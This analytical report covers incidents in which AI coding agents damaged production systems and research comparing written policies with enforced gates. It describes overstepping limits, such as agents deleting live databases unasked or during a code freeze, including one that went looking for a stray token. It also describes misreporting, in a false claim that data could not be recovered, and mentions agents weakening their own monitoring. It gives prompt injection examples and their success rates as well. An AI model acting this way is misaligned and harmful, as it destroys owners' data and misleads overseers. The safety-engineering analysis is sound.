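Companies now have a standard way to collect this information, but they don't have to publish it. After Texas City, the CSB called for process-safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for them in 2010. The standard has four tiers, and demands on safety systems belong in the third. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that the first two tiers are suitable for national public reporting, while the third and fourth are for internal use. Outsiders can therefore learn more about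 releases than about trips that prevented a release. Segmentation is even harder to assess, since an intruder who gives up at a boundary may leave nothing recognisable as an attack.

The owner of an agent can easily collect better evidence, because a policy gate can record every request it allows or refuses. Suppose engineers review a year's records and find that the gate correctly refused 40 destructive changes and let two through. They can then estimate that the gate misses about 5% of such changes, provided the 40 include no false alarms and the engineers have found every destructive change that the gate allowed.

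## Cases of agents damaging production systems, 2025 to 2026

Few companies publish which actions their policy gates block, so most public evidence about agents in production comes from people whose agents destroyed something. In four cases between July 2025 and April 2026, none involving an attacker, someone directly involved described what happened or the company responsible issued a statement.

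### One database for testing and live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He was using Replit, a platform where users describe software in plain language and an agent writes and runs it. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

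Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent didn't need to find a credential, because the platform gave it access to a single database that served both the test version and the live app. Lemkin hadn't realised that the two shared a database.

The agent then generated a message that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the message, he might have given up on data that Replit could still restore.

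Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company began giving apps separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database, so a column that the agent removed during testing can still disappear from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

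The company also announced a planning-only mode that lets the agent discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. Because the databases are now separate, breaking a freeze at least no longer exposes the live data directly.

### Two explanations for an outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, a system that AWS customers use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Financial Times). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided that the best option was to "delete and recreate the environment".

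Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. In a further comment quoted by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

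The two explanations are compatible. The newspaper's sources described what created the demand on AWS's safeguards, and Amazon described why no safeguard stopped the deletion. If the role hadn't allowed the agent to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the agent's request. Amazon's remedy fits this reading, because mandatory peer review for production access involves a second person before a decision takes effect. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

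Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the agent is still relevant because an engineer might choose such a drastic repair much less often. Nobody has published the instructions Kiro received or the log of its actions, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke a rule. Neither side explains in its account how engineers restored the service.

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that a second outage had involved another of the company's tools, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The public evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

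### A swapped state file at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He published a timeline the following month, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and gave more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev managed his infrastructure with Terraform, which tracks it in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. The agent advised against this and recommended a separate project, which would have created the boundary between the two that was later missing.

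The accident then took several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create about a hundred resources.
2. He had switched off permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan when he noticed. He stopped it, but it had created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, not to touch production and to show him a list first.
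4. He copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the one that described production.
5. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought it would remove only the duplicates and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS had kept a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and its support staff used it to restore the database about 24 hours later, after he paid for a higher level of support.

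As with the misnamed folder, the rule against touching production didn't help. Grigorev made the same mistake as the agent, so his approval wasn't an independent check. Deletion protection on the database would have blocked the deletion whatever the state file contained, and he switched it on afterwards. He notes that a command can still turn it off, so it protects better against a mistaken deletion than against an agent that would disable it to complete one.

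He also set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This is a proof test of the recovery path, which he had never fully tested before the accident. He wrote in his post that agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. In the interview, he said he had still kept a single AWS account because separate accounts would be too much work for one person. He thinks a team should use separate accounts so that an agent working in development has no path to production.

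### PocketOS and the deletion that skipped the delay

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

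The agent searched for a credential and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. The request also deleted the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

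Crane placed the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so it happened on 24 April 2026. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Crane's message of 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces.

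Railway already had a protective function for deleted volumes, but it covered only deletions made through the dashboard, the company's website for managing services. Railway kept that data for 48 hours and emailed administrators a link to restore it. When a program deleted a volume through the programming interface, as the agent did, Railway erased the data immediately.

Abdelwahab had earlier explained the delay in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. On the dashboard route, Railway checked that the user was an administrator and, if the user had set up two-factor authentication, asked for the second factor. The code then checked for a setting that requested a delay. If the setting was off, or if details such as the user's identity were missing, the code deleted the volume immediately. A fail-safe design would keep the data whenever information was missing.

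Railway's staff knew that deletions through the programming interface bypassed a safeguard. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked for help in a forum thread (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had two conflicting volumes and had used the interface to delete the one with the production data by mistake. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the interface "bypasses this safeguard". Like the sticking gauge at Buncefield, this incident was a warning shortly before a larger accident involving the same equipment. Railway changed the interface only after the PocketOS deletion.

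**Railway's account.** Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the deletion but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make these options obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

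A token limited to staging would have stopped this agent. But PocketOS probably needed to manage the web domains of its live service, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that can change domains but not delete volumes. Crane asked for tokens limited by operation, which would allow one without the other.

They also differ on backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. That makes the full recovery less surprising. But PocketOS couldn't see, test or restore those copies itself, and they couldn't keep its business running during the days it took to locate them.

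Railway now also delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May. It delays the deletion of backups too, and it promised to make clearer what each token can do. The delay stopped one customer from installing a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, according to the forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. The delay is also short, so a deletion made on a Friday afternoon can be undone only until Sunday afternoon.

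Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as approval by text message. This is sensible, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. Railway's chief executive had responded to the news by writing, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an agent behaves. Such tests can make a company's own agent less likely to send a bad request, but they don't change how the interface handles a request from someone else's agent.

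Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's tool server, which offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a tool server can't stop an agent from sending requests directly to the API, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Cases since July 2026

In late July 2026, ten minutes into a session with an agent, a developer found every table in a production database empty. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) reports that Supabase hosted the database. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) adds that Claude Opus 5 had confused production with a test environment and that backups saved only part of the data.

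Madden leads the team behind Prisma, a tool for managing databases, and presents the case as an example of a hazard in its older versions. To plan a change, these versions used a disposable "shadow" database, which they wiped without asking at the start of every run. If someone gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, planning a change would erase the live data. Madden doesn't set out the full chain of events, so this explanation is likely but not established.

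The post is more useful on why warnings fail. When a database tool stops a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the stop, for example "Use the --accept-data-loss flag". An agent trying to complete the command can follow that instruction. The new version of Prisma stores a marker in each database that records its current structure, and it refuses any change planned for a different structure. This check is a permissive that doesn't depend on the agent knowing which database it is connected to. Prisma is promoting its own product, but Madden admits its main limit: "No tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys".

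In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had apparently deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. These press reports are not enough to establish which barrier was missing. The same month, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

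### Confessions as evidence

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent generated a long apology that listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Many headlines presented it the same way.

An agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused its action. When a user asks a model why it ran a command, the model generates an answer from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the command, the result and usually an accusation. It doesn't replay the computation that produced the command. The answer may be correct, but it would probably sound just as convincing if it weren't. At Replit, the agent's output included both an admission that it had "panicked" and a false claim that nobody could recover the data.

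The PocketOS confession has a similar weakness. It quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but git is software that stores versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent therefore broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording. According to the confession, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, this was partly an honest error about what the volume held, but the agent still overreached by searching for a token and deleting a volume unasked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot.

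The request, the token's permissions and the interface's behaviour are better evidence than the apology, and Railway confirmed all three. They also point to problems an engineer can fix, such as the token covering the whole account and the interface having no delay, which the apology doesn't mention.

### Would a better prompt have been enough?

| Case | Was there an independent interlock? | Was there a zone boundary? | Would a better prompt have sufficed? |
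|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | No; the code freeze was only text | No; tests and live data shared one database | Probably not; eleven warnings had failed |
| Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer | None that stopped the deletion; peer review became mandatory later | Not an effective one; the engineer's role reached further than expected | Unknown; nobody has published the instructions |
| DataTalks.Club | No; deletion protection was off | No; one state file came to cover both projects | Perhaps, if it had banned "terraform destroy" outright |
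| PocketOS and Railway | Only for deletions through the dashboard | Not an effective one; a stray token connected staging to production | Perhaps, if it had banned the use of any token the agent found |

The "perhaps" answers depend on hindsight, because someone would have had to foresee that the agent would search for a token or unpack a state file and written a rule against it, and the model would then have had to follow that rule. Deletion protection doesn't require anyone to guess why an agent might try to delete a database. The comparison is unusually direct at Railway, where the dashboard already delayed deletions and the same delay would have preserved the volume if it had applied to the agent's request.

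Like investigations of industrial accidents, the table leaves out the times when a safeguard worked, so it makes written rules look less reliable than they are.

### What incident collections can show

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) contains the largest coded set of cases relevant to these questions. It covers 62 incidents, including 35 from the public AI Incident Database and 26 from company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures. Each incident is assigned to one of four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, or the engineering operations that release and monitor agents. The assigned layer is the first one that would have interrupted the incident if that layer had worked properly.

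By that rule, 52 of the 62 incidents (84%) belonged to the individual agent. Of these, 43 (83%) also involved a failure in engineering operations, and 36 (69%) a failure in human supervision. The paper uses these overlaps to argue that controls on the individual agent aren't enough. In one passage it applies the 83% to all incidents, but the matching figure for all incidents is 82%, because 51 of the 62 involved more than one layer.

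The paper's controls for the individual agent include narrow credentials and automatic shutdown, so the 84% doesn't mean that a better model or prompt would have prevented those incidents. Under that definition, the PocketOS deletion would probably fall in this group, even though people had chosen the token's permissions. The authors acknowledge that their rule tends to assign incidents to the first layer. The most common failures in that layer were also attacks, such as prompt injection that leaked data or transferred money, so the set is less informative about honest errors and overreach.

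The coding has weaknesses too. One language model coded the material twice, with differently worded instructions, and the first author settled disagreements. The two rounds had an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement with a model from another company was 0.64. Settling those disagreements added 13 incidents, one of which the authors later removed, so about a fifth of the final set depended on the second model. The authors were also testing their own framework.

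The yearly counts are a poor guide to how often agents cause damage. The paper calls the record "accelerating", but it contains 37 incidents from 2025 and only 11 from the first seven months of 2026, a lower monthly rate. Agents surely didn't become rarer in 2026, and the drop is more likely due to a delay between incidents and their entry in a database.

Summaries can introduce errors as well. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had so far waited for an answer about recovery. Security companies publish larger counts, such as the 188 cases of damage without an attacker in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so its list is best used to find first-hand accounts.

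The contents of the collections also depend on who reports an incident. Crane and Grigorev published their own mistakes, while the Kiro outage became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. In March 2026, an internal note at Amazon's retail business listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the company removed the reference before a meeting on the subject. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

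Press attention creates a bias in the other direction. Two Railway customers lost production volumes in April 2026 through the same programming interface. An agent made one of the deletions, and that incident made international news. The other had no known agent involved and got a single reply from Railway's staff on a support forum. A database built from news reports would include only the agent's deletion, so it couldn't show whether agents make this mistake more often than people do.

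## Experiments comparing written instructions with enforced rules

Researchers can test how a safeguard changes an agent's behavior by running the same tasks repeatedly and changing only the safeguard. Incident reports don't allow this comparison. Several researchers have used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent receives the company's policy as text, along with tools that read and change a database. In the airline version, the tools carry out any well-formed request, so the agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. An engineer creates the same situation by giving an agent a cloud credential with broad permissions and a written rule against using some of them.

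### Rules in the prompt

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran the airline tasks with Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. Although the agent had the policy in its prompt, 66.3% of the calls that changed the database broke a rule. Many of these violations involved a rule that the customer must confirm each change. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the figure drops to 36.8%. In the shop tasks, 30.8% of the changes broke a rule.

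A stronger model does better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *AgentPolicyForge*, although the requests there pushed it towards violations. The written policy also caused the agent to refuse about 9% of harmless requests, while it refused none without the policy.

Hostile text in the agent's inputs is a harder test. Yu and colleagues also tested their Gemma agent on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 35% to 47% of banking runs, depending on the attack. Larger models aren't always safer. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on other attacks. Direct prompt injection succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% against one about eleven times its size, probably because the larger model was better at completing the attacker's task. The rate was 40.3% for the largest model, which came from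 a later release.

The same policy text can reduce one model's violations and increase another's. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on planning responses to security incidents. Adding a block of policy text cut the share of GPT's runs with a violation from 54% to 47% but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. The result covers one version of the prompt, so it doesn't show that Claude generally handles policies badly. But a company can't assume a new rule will help until it has tested the rule with its own model.

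Even a model that tries to follow a rule may lack the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models with an organisation's rules in the prompt but without details about the people and data involved. The rules cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases (41%). The misnamed folder of customer records poses the same problem, because a rule about customer data is of little use if nothing the agent sees identifies the data. A gate helps here only if it can get the missing fact from somewhere else.

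### Model-based reviewers

AgentPolicyForge trained a model with 14 billion parameters to judge each proposed call against the written policy. In scenarios similar to its training data, the model let violations through in 8.2% of threat episodes, compared with 14.8% for the agent that had only the policy in its prompt. In less familiar scenarios, the figures were 7.9% and 13.2%. The paper reports these differences as relative cuts of 44% and 40%. The model also blocked slightly fewer harmless requests than the prompted agent refused.

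The reviewer let violations through in 44 of the 535 familiar threat episodes, instead of 79. About one in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about eight attempts, instead of four or five. Letting fewer violations through helps against occasional mistakes, but it only delays someone who can keep trying. Attackers who adapt to learned defences have defeated many of them.

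The experiment also tested prompting and reviewing only separately. The agent whose calls the reviewer judged had never seen the policy, so the results don't show how well the two work together. If they failed independently, about 1% of threat episodes would get past both. If the same requests misled both (a common-cause failure), the figure could stay near 8%.

The test was fairly easy in some ways, because the researchers built the policies from templates, a program could determine each violation from a single call, and the attacks didn't adapt to the finished reviewer. On recorded runs from another benchmark, the reviewer missed violations in 19% of the threatening runs and blocked something in two-thirds of the harmless ones, although there were only 18 of those. The researchers had also written executable checks to help label their data, but they didn't test the reviewer against them.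 They point out that a company can use complete checks directly where it has them. A trained reviewer is therefore most useful for rules that nobody has turned into code.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared extra instructions with reviewers more directly. Six models worked through 580 scenarios involving email, calendars, customer service and similar office work. Adding safety instructions to the prompt changed a model's score by between −0.3 and +5.5 points. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each call before it ran raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and the gain was larger than the one from instructions for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail.

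Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Their score measures correct task completion more than safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped to generate the scenarios and marked the results. If it makes the same mistake about a situation when reviewing and when marking, the score will be too high.

Using a second model to review changes also slows the agent. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a reviewer that reads the whole conversation before each change to the database, and found that runs took 74% longer on average. Their own gate, written in code, made each decision in microseconds.

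### Gates written in code

With that gate in place, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Task success held steady or improved, so many of the missing changes were probably ones the agent shouldn't have made.

In the banking test, the policy allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent instead sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 such tasks.

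Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate, LeanGuard, in Lean 4, a language for programs and computer-checked proofs. They wrote 45 rules to cover the parts of the τ²-bench policies that a program can enforce. They then ran each of five Qwen models on 278 tasks under three conditions: without the gate, with a gate that reported only that a call hadn't run, and with a gate that also gave the reason.

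| Result for all five models | No gate | Gate without reasons | Gate with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judge model found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | Does not apply | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate, none of the calls it denied ran. This confirms that the gate worked as built, but it is little evidence about whether the rules were right, because the experiment used the same rules to block calls and to count violations.

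The judge model compared the agents' actions with the original written policy, so its figures are a partial check on the gate's rules. It still flagged 6.5% of runs that used the gate that gave reasons. The researchers examined these runs and found that the judge had made some mistakes, but also that the gate's rules left out some requirements. The judge's figures are best treated as approximate, because of these mistakes and because it was one of the models under test.

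Chance could easily explain the drop in task success from 72.7% to 70.9%. The drop to 68.9% when agents weren't told why calls were blocked is harder to attribute to chance. An agent that doesn't know why a call failed often sends it again. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when it wasn't given reasons, and 144 calls for 104 actions when it was.

When the researchers gave the agents read-only permission, success on harmless tasks fell much further, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. Direct prompt injection succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required a change, success stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Removing write access therefore has little effect on how well an agent investigates faults, but it doesn't help a company that wants the agent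 to repair them.

Blocking actions can even increase task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four small gates to the airline tasks and ran each of the 50 tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A second set of runs, with 750 in each condition, gave nearly the same improvement in success.

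The reason is that 78% of the agent's failures without gates were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent therefore had no reason to try anything else. A refusal prevents the wrong change and gives the agent a chance to find a permitted one. The agent doesn't always find one, and on one task it kept running into the same refusal and failed every time.

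One gate produced nearly all the improvement. It checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. A gate on baggage charges was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, and removing it raised task success. The researchers also let a call proceed if a gate crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may suit a test of task success, but an interlock on deleting a database needs a fail-safe design, which would block the call instead.

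The difference from LeanGuard's result probably comes from how often agents made forbidden changes. Sankar and colleagues found them in only about 2% of runs without a gate, so a gate could improve few tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight shop tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, and much of it came from a bug that blocked valid second attempts.

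In the researchers' main experiment, the agent had the general policy in its prompt, but they didn't test a prompt that stressed the four rules the gates enforced. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining the refusal. This limits how much the experiment can help in choosing between written and enforced rules. A later model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but they ran that test only once.

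The infrastructure prototype by He and Yu is the closest of these gates to production work, but its evidence is the weakest. They wrote their own test requests and didn't measure whether an agent could still complete a task after a refusal. Their timings are more useful. The gate typically added 12.4 milliseconds, of which 6.8 went to checking the written rules. The rest was spent fetching facts about the system, comparing them with the agent's stated reason and recording the decision. 95% of checks finished within 21.7 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters when the model takes seconds to respond.

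### How a gate decides on one call

Sankar and colleagues illustrate their gate with a shop customer who wants to exchange an item. One of the agent's tools returns text planted by an attacker, who claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and tells the agent to charge the price difference to a particular gift card. The agent treats the text as true and proposes the exchange with that card.

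The gate then works through the following steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the shop's software receives it and checks that the arguments have the right form.
2. It takes a snapshot of the shop's database and looks up its own log of earlier events.
3. It checks that the order belongs to the customer, which it does.
4. It looks for a record that the customer confirmed this exact exchange and finds none. The planted text doesn't count, because text in a tool's output can't serve as evidence.
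5. It looks for the gift card on the customer's account and doesn't find it.
6. It refuses the call and tells the agent which rules failed, with a hint to ask the customer for confirmation.

The agent asks the customer, who confirms on a screen that the model doesn't control. When the agent sends a call that meets the rules, the gate records it before letting it run. If the shop's software then fails to answer, the agent can't repeat the exchange thinking that nothing happened. The confirmation also expires after one use, so it can't cover a second change.

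The general rule behind the decision is:

Allow = at least one permission applies AND every requirement holds AND no prohibition applies AND every necessary check ran without error

Because of the last condition, a missing or unreadable database record causes a refusal and can't count as a "no" that satisfies another rule.

Sankar and colleagues proved that their gate program makes exactly the decisions that the formal rules require, but the proof doesn't cover the facts that the gate receives. In the experiments, another model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation wrongly. The gate then applied the rules correctly to a false record.

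The gate also checks only tool calls, so an attack can succeed without a forbidden call, for example by making the agent give a patient dangerous advice. In the customer-service and travel tasks, 30.2% of attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Effects that arise through scripts

For an agent with a command shell, a bigger gap is that a tool call can have effects that don't appear in the call. The agent might write a script that deletes a database, and later ask to run "cleanup.sh". A gate that checks for deletion commands would register only a request to write a file and a request to run one. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the gate, because ordinary build and test programs start many other programs.

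Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, first studied what people ask of coding agents. They collected the instruction files, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, from 64 popular software projects and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or put conditions on an action. The rest described the project.

The policies differ in what a program would have to see in order to check them:

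| What the policy concerns | Share of 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or communication | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one way of declaring variables instead of another |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| The order of events or the movement of data | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

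A program could in principle check 83% of the policies, but 74% of those depend on context that the text doesn't give. To enforce the rule about tests, for example, a program needs to know which command runs the project's tests. Other policies, such as a ban on updating software packages without approval, depend on the current task. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

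*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production systems. In both cases, the developer had just created the table as temporary working space and intended to rebuild it, so the deletion was legitimate even though it looked alarming in the logs. A ban on deleting tables would have blocked this work. A better rule would check who created the table and when, but the gate would need a reliable record of both.

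ActPlane enforces rules in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program uses to open files, start other programs and make connections. It can therefore track a script and anything the script starts. One of its rules terminates an attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. An agent that knows the project can translate a vague instruction into such a rule. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those loaded before it started.

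Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on 190 recorded runs based on 38 rules. In 114 of the runs, the agent broke a rule, either directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. In the other 76, it complied. The researchers let an agent continue each run after any refusal and used a judge model to assess whether the agent ended up following the rule.

| Safeguard | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs left undisturbed, of 76 |
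|---|---|---|
| Second model that judges tool calls | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns that match forbidden tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| Tracking of data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 |

With explanations, ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of the runs, compared with 45% to 54% for the other safeguards. It did better mainly on scripts and hidden actions, and about as well as the others on direct violations. The researchers designed the test to include the indirect routes that ActPlane can detect, so the gap would be smaller in work that involves few scripts.

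The explanations had a large effect in this experiment too. Without them, ActPlane still detected about three-quarters of the violations, but the agent then complied in less than a third of those cases. With them, the agent nearly always complied. But ActPlane also disturbed 18 compliant runs instead of 1, nearly always because a rule was too broad. An agent is probably more likely to follow a bad rule when the rule is clearly explained.

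The kernel checks added 1.9% to the running time of recorded agent work and at most 8.4% to that of compiling Linux, a much heavier job.

In a second experiment, agents worked through 361 office tasks that invited unsafe actions. Without enforcement, 106 ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28, and it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. Some of the misses involved harmful messages or file contents, which it wasn't designed to assess. Others involved changes inside another service, such as its database.

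The last kind of miss matters most for agents that manage cloud systems. The kernel on the agent's machine can detect a connection to a cloud provider, but not necessarily whether the request inside it lists storage volumes or deletes one. To the kernel, the request that deleted PocketOS's database might have looked like any other connection to Railway. Operating system enforcement can therefore control scripts well on the agent's own machine, but only the provider's check or a narrow credential can reliably control what they do elsewhere.

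### Turning written rules into code

Writing gates by hand is slow, and people often stop before covering the whole policy. In earlier work on an agent for medical records, researchers wrote a policy of 88 rules and turned 23 of them into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to translate the same policy into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. One model drafted the rules, a conventional program checked their syntax and looked for contradictions, and other models judged whether the rules matched the original text. Failed drafts went back for revision.

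Mondl and colleagues applied the translated Cedar rules to recorded runs of the medical agent. In ordinary tasks with the basic tools, the agent tried to change a record in 89 runs, and the rules blocked all 89. With two more restricted sets of tools, they blocked 79 of 84 such runs and 85 of 86. The researchers present this as evidence that the translated rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. But these tasks were harmless, so an agent that behaved the same way under these rules could hardly update a record.

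The figures don't show how much the rules would hinder agents in live use, because the recorded agents couldn't respond to a refusal. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. An agent running live might have complied after a refusal and continued. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not usefulness, and acknowledge that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

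Cedar also does not store earlier requests. Enforcing "get confirmation first" therefore requires another program to record the confirmation and pass it to Cedar with the next request. Enforcement then depends on that program as much as on the translation.

Yu and colleagues studied translation errors in more detail, using their own rule format instead of Cedar. A model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two login tools, so nobody could ever have started a conversation. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent used any of eight tools that only read information.

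Structural faults of this kind appeared in 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. A fairly simple program found them by comparing each rule with the tool definitions, then repaired or rejected the faulty ones. When a more capable model wrote the rules, six of its 91 drafts still relied on information that the tool in question doesn't receive.

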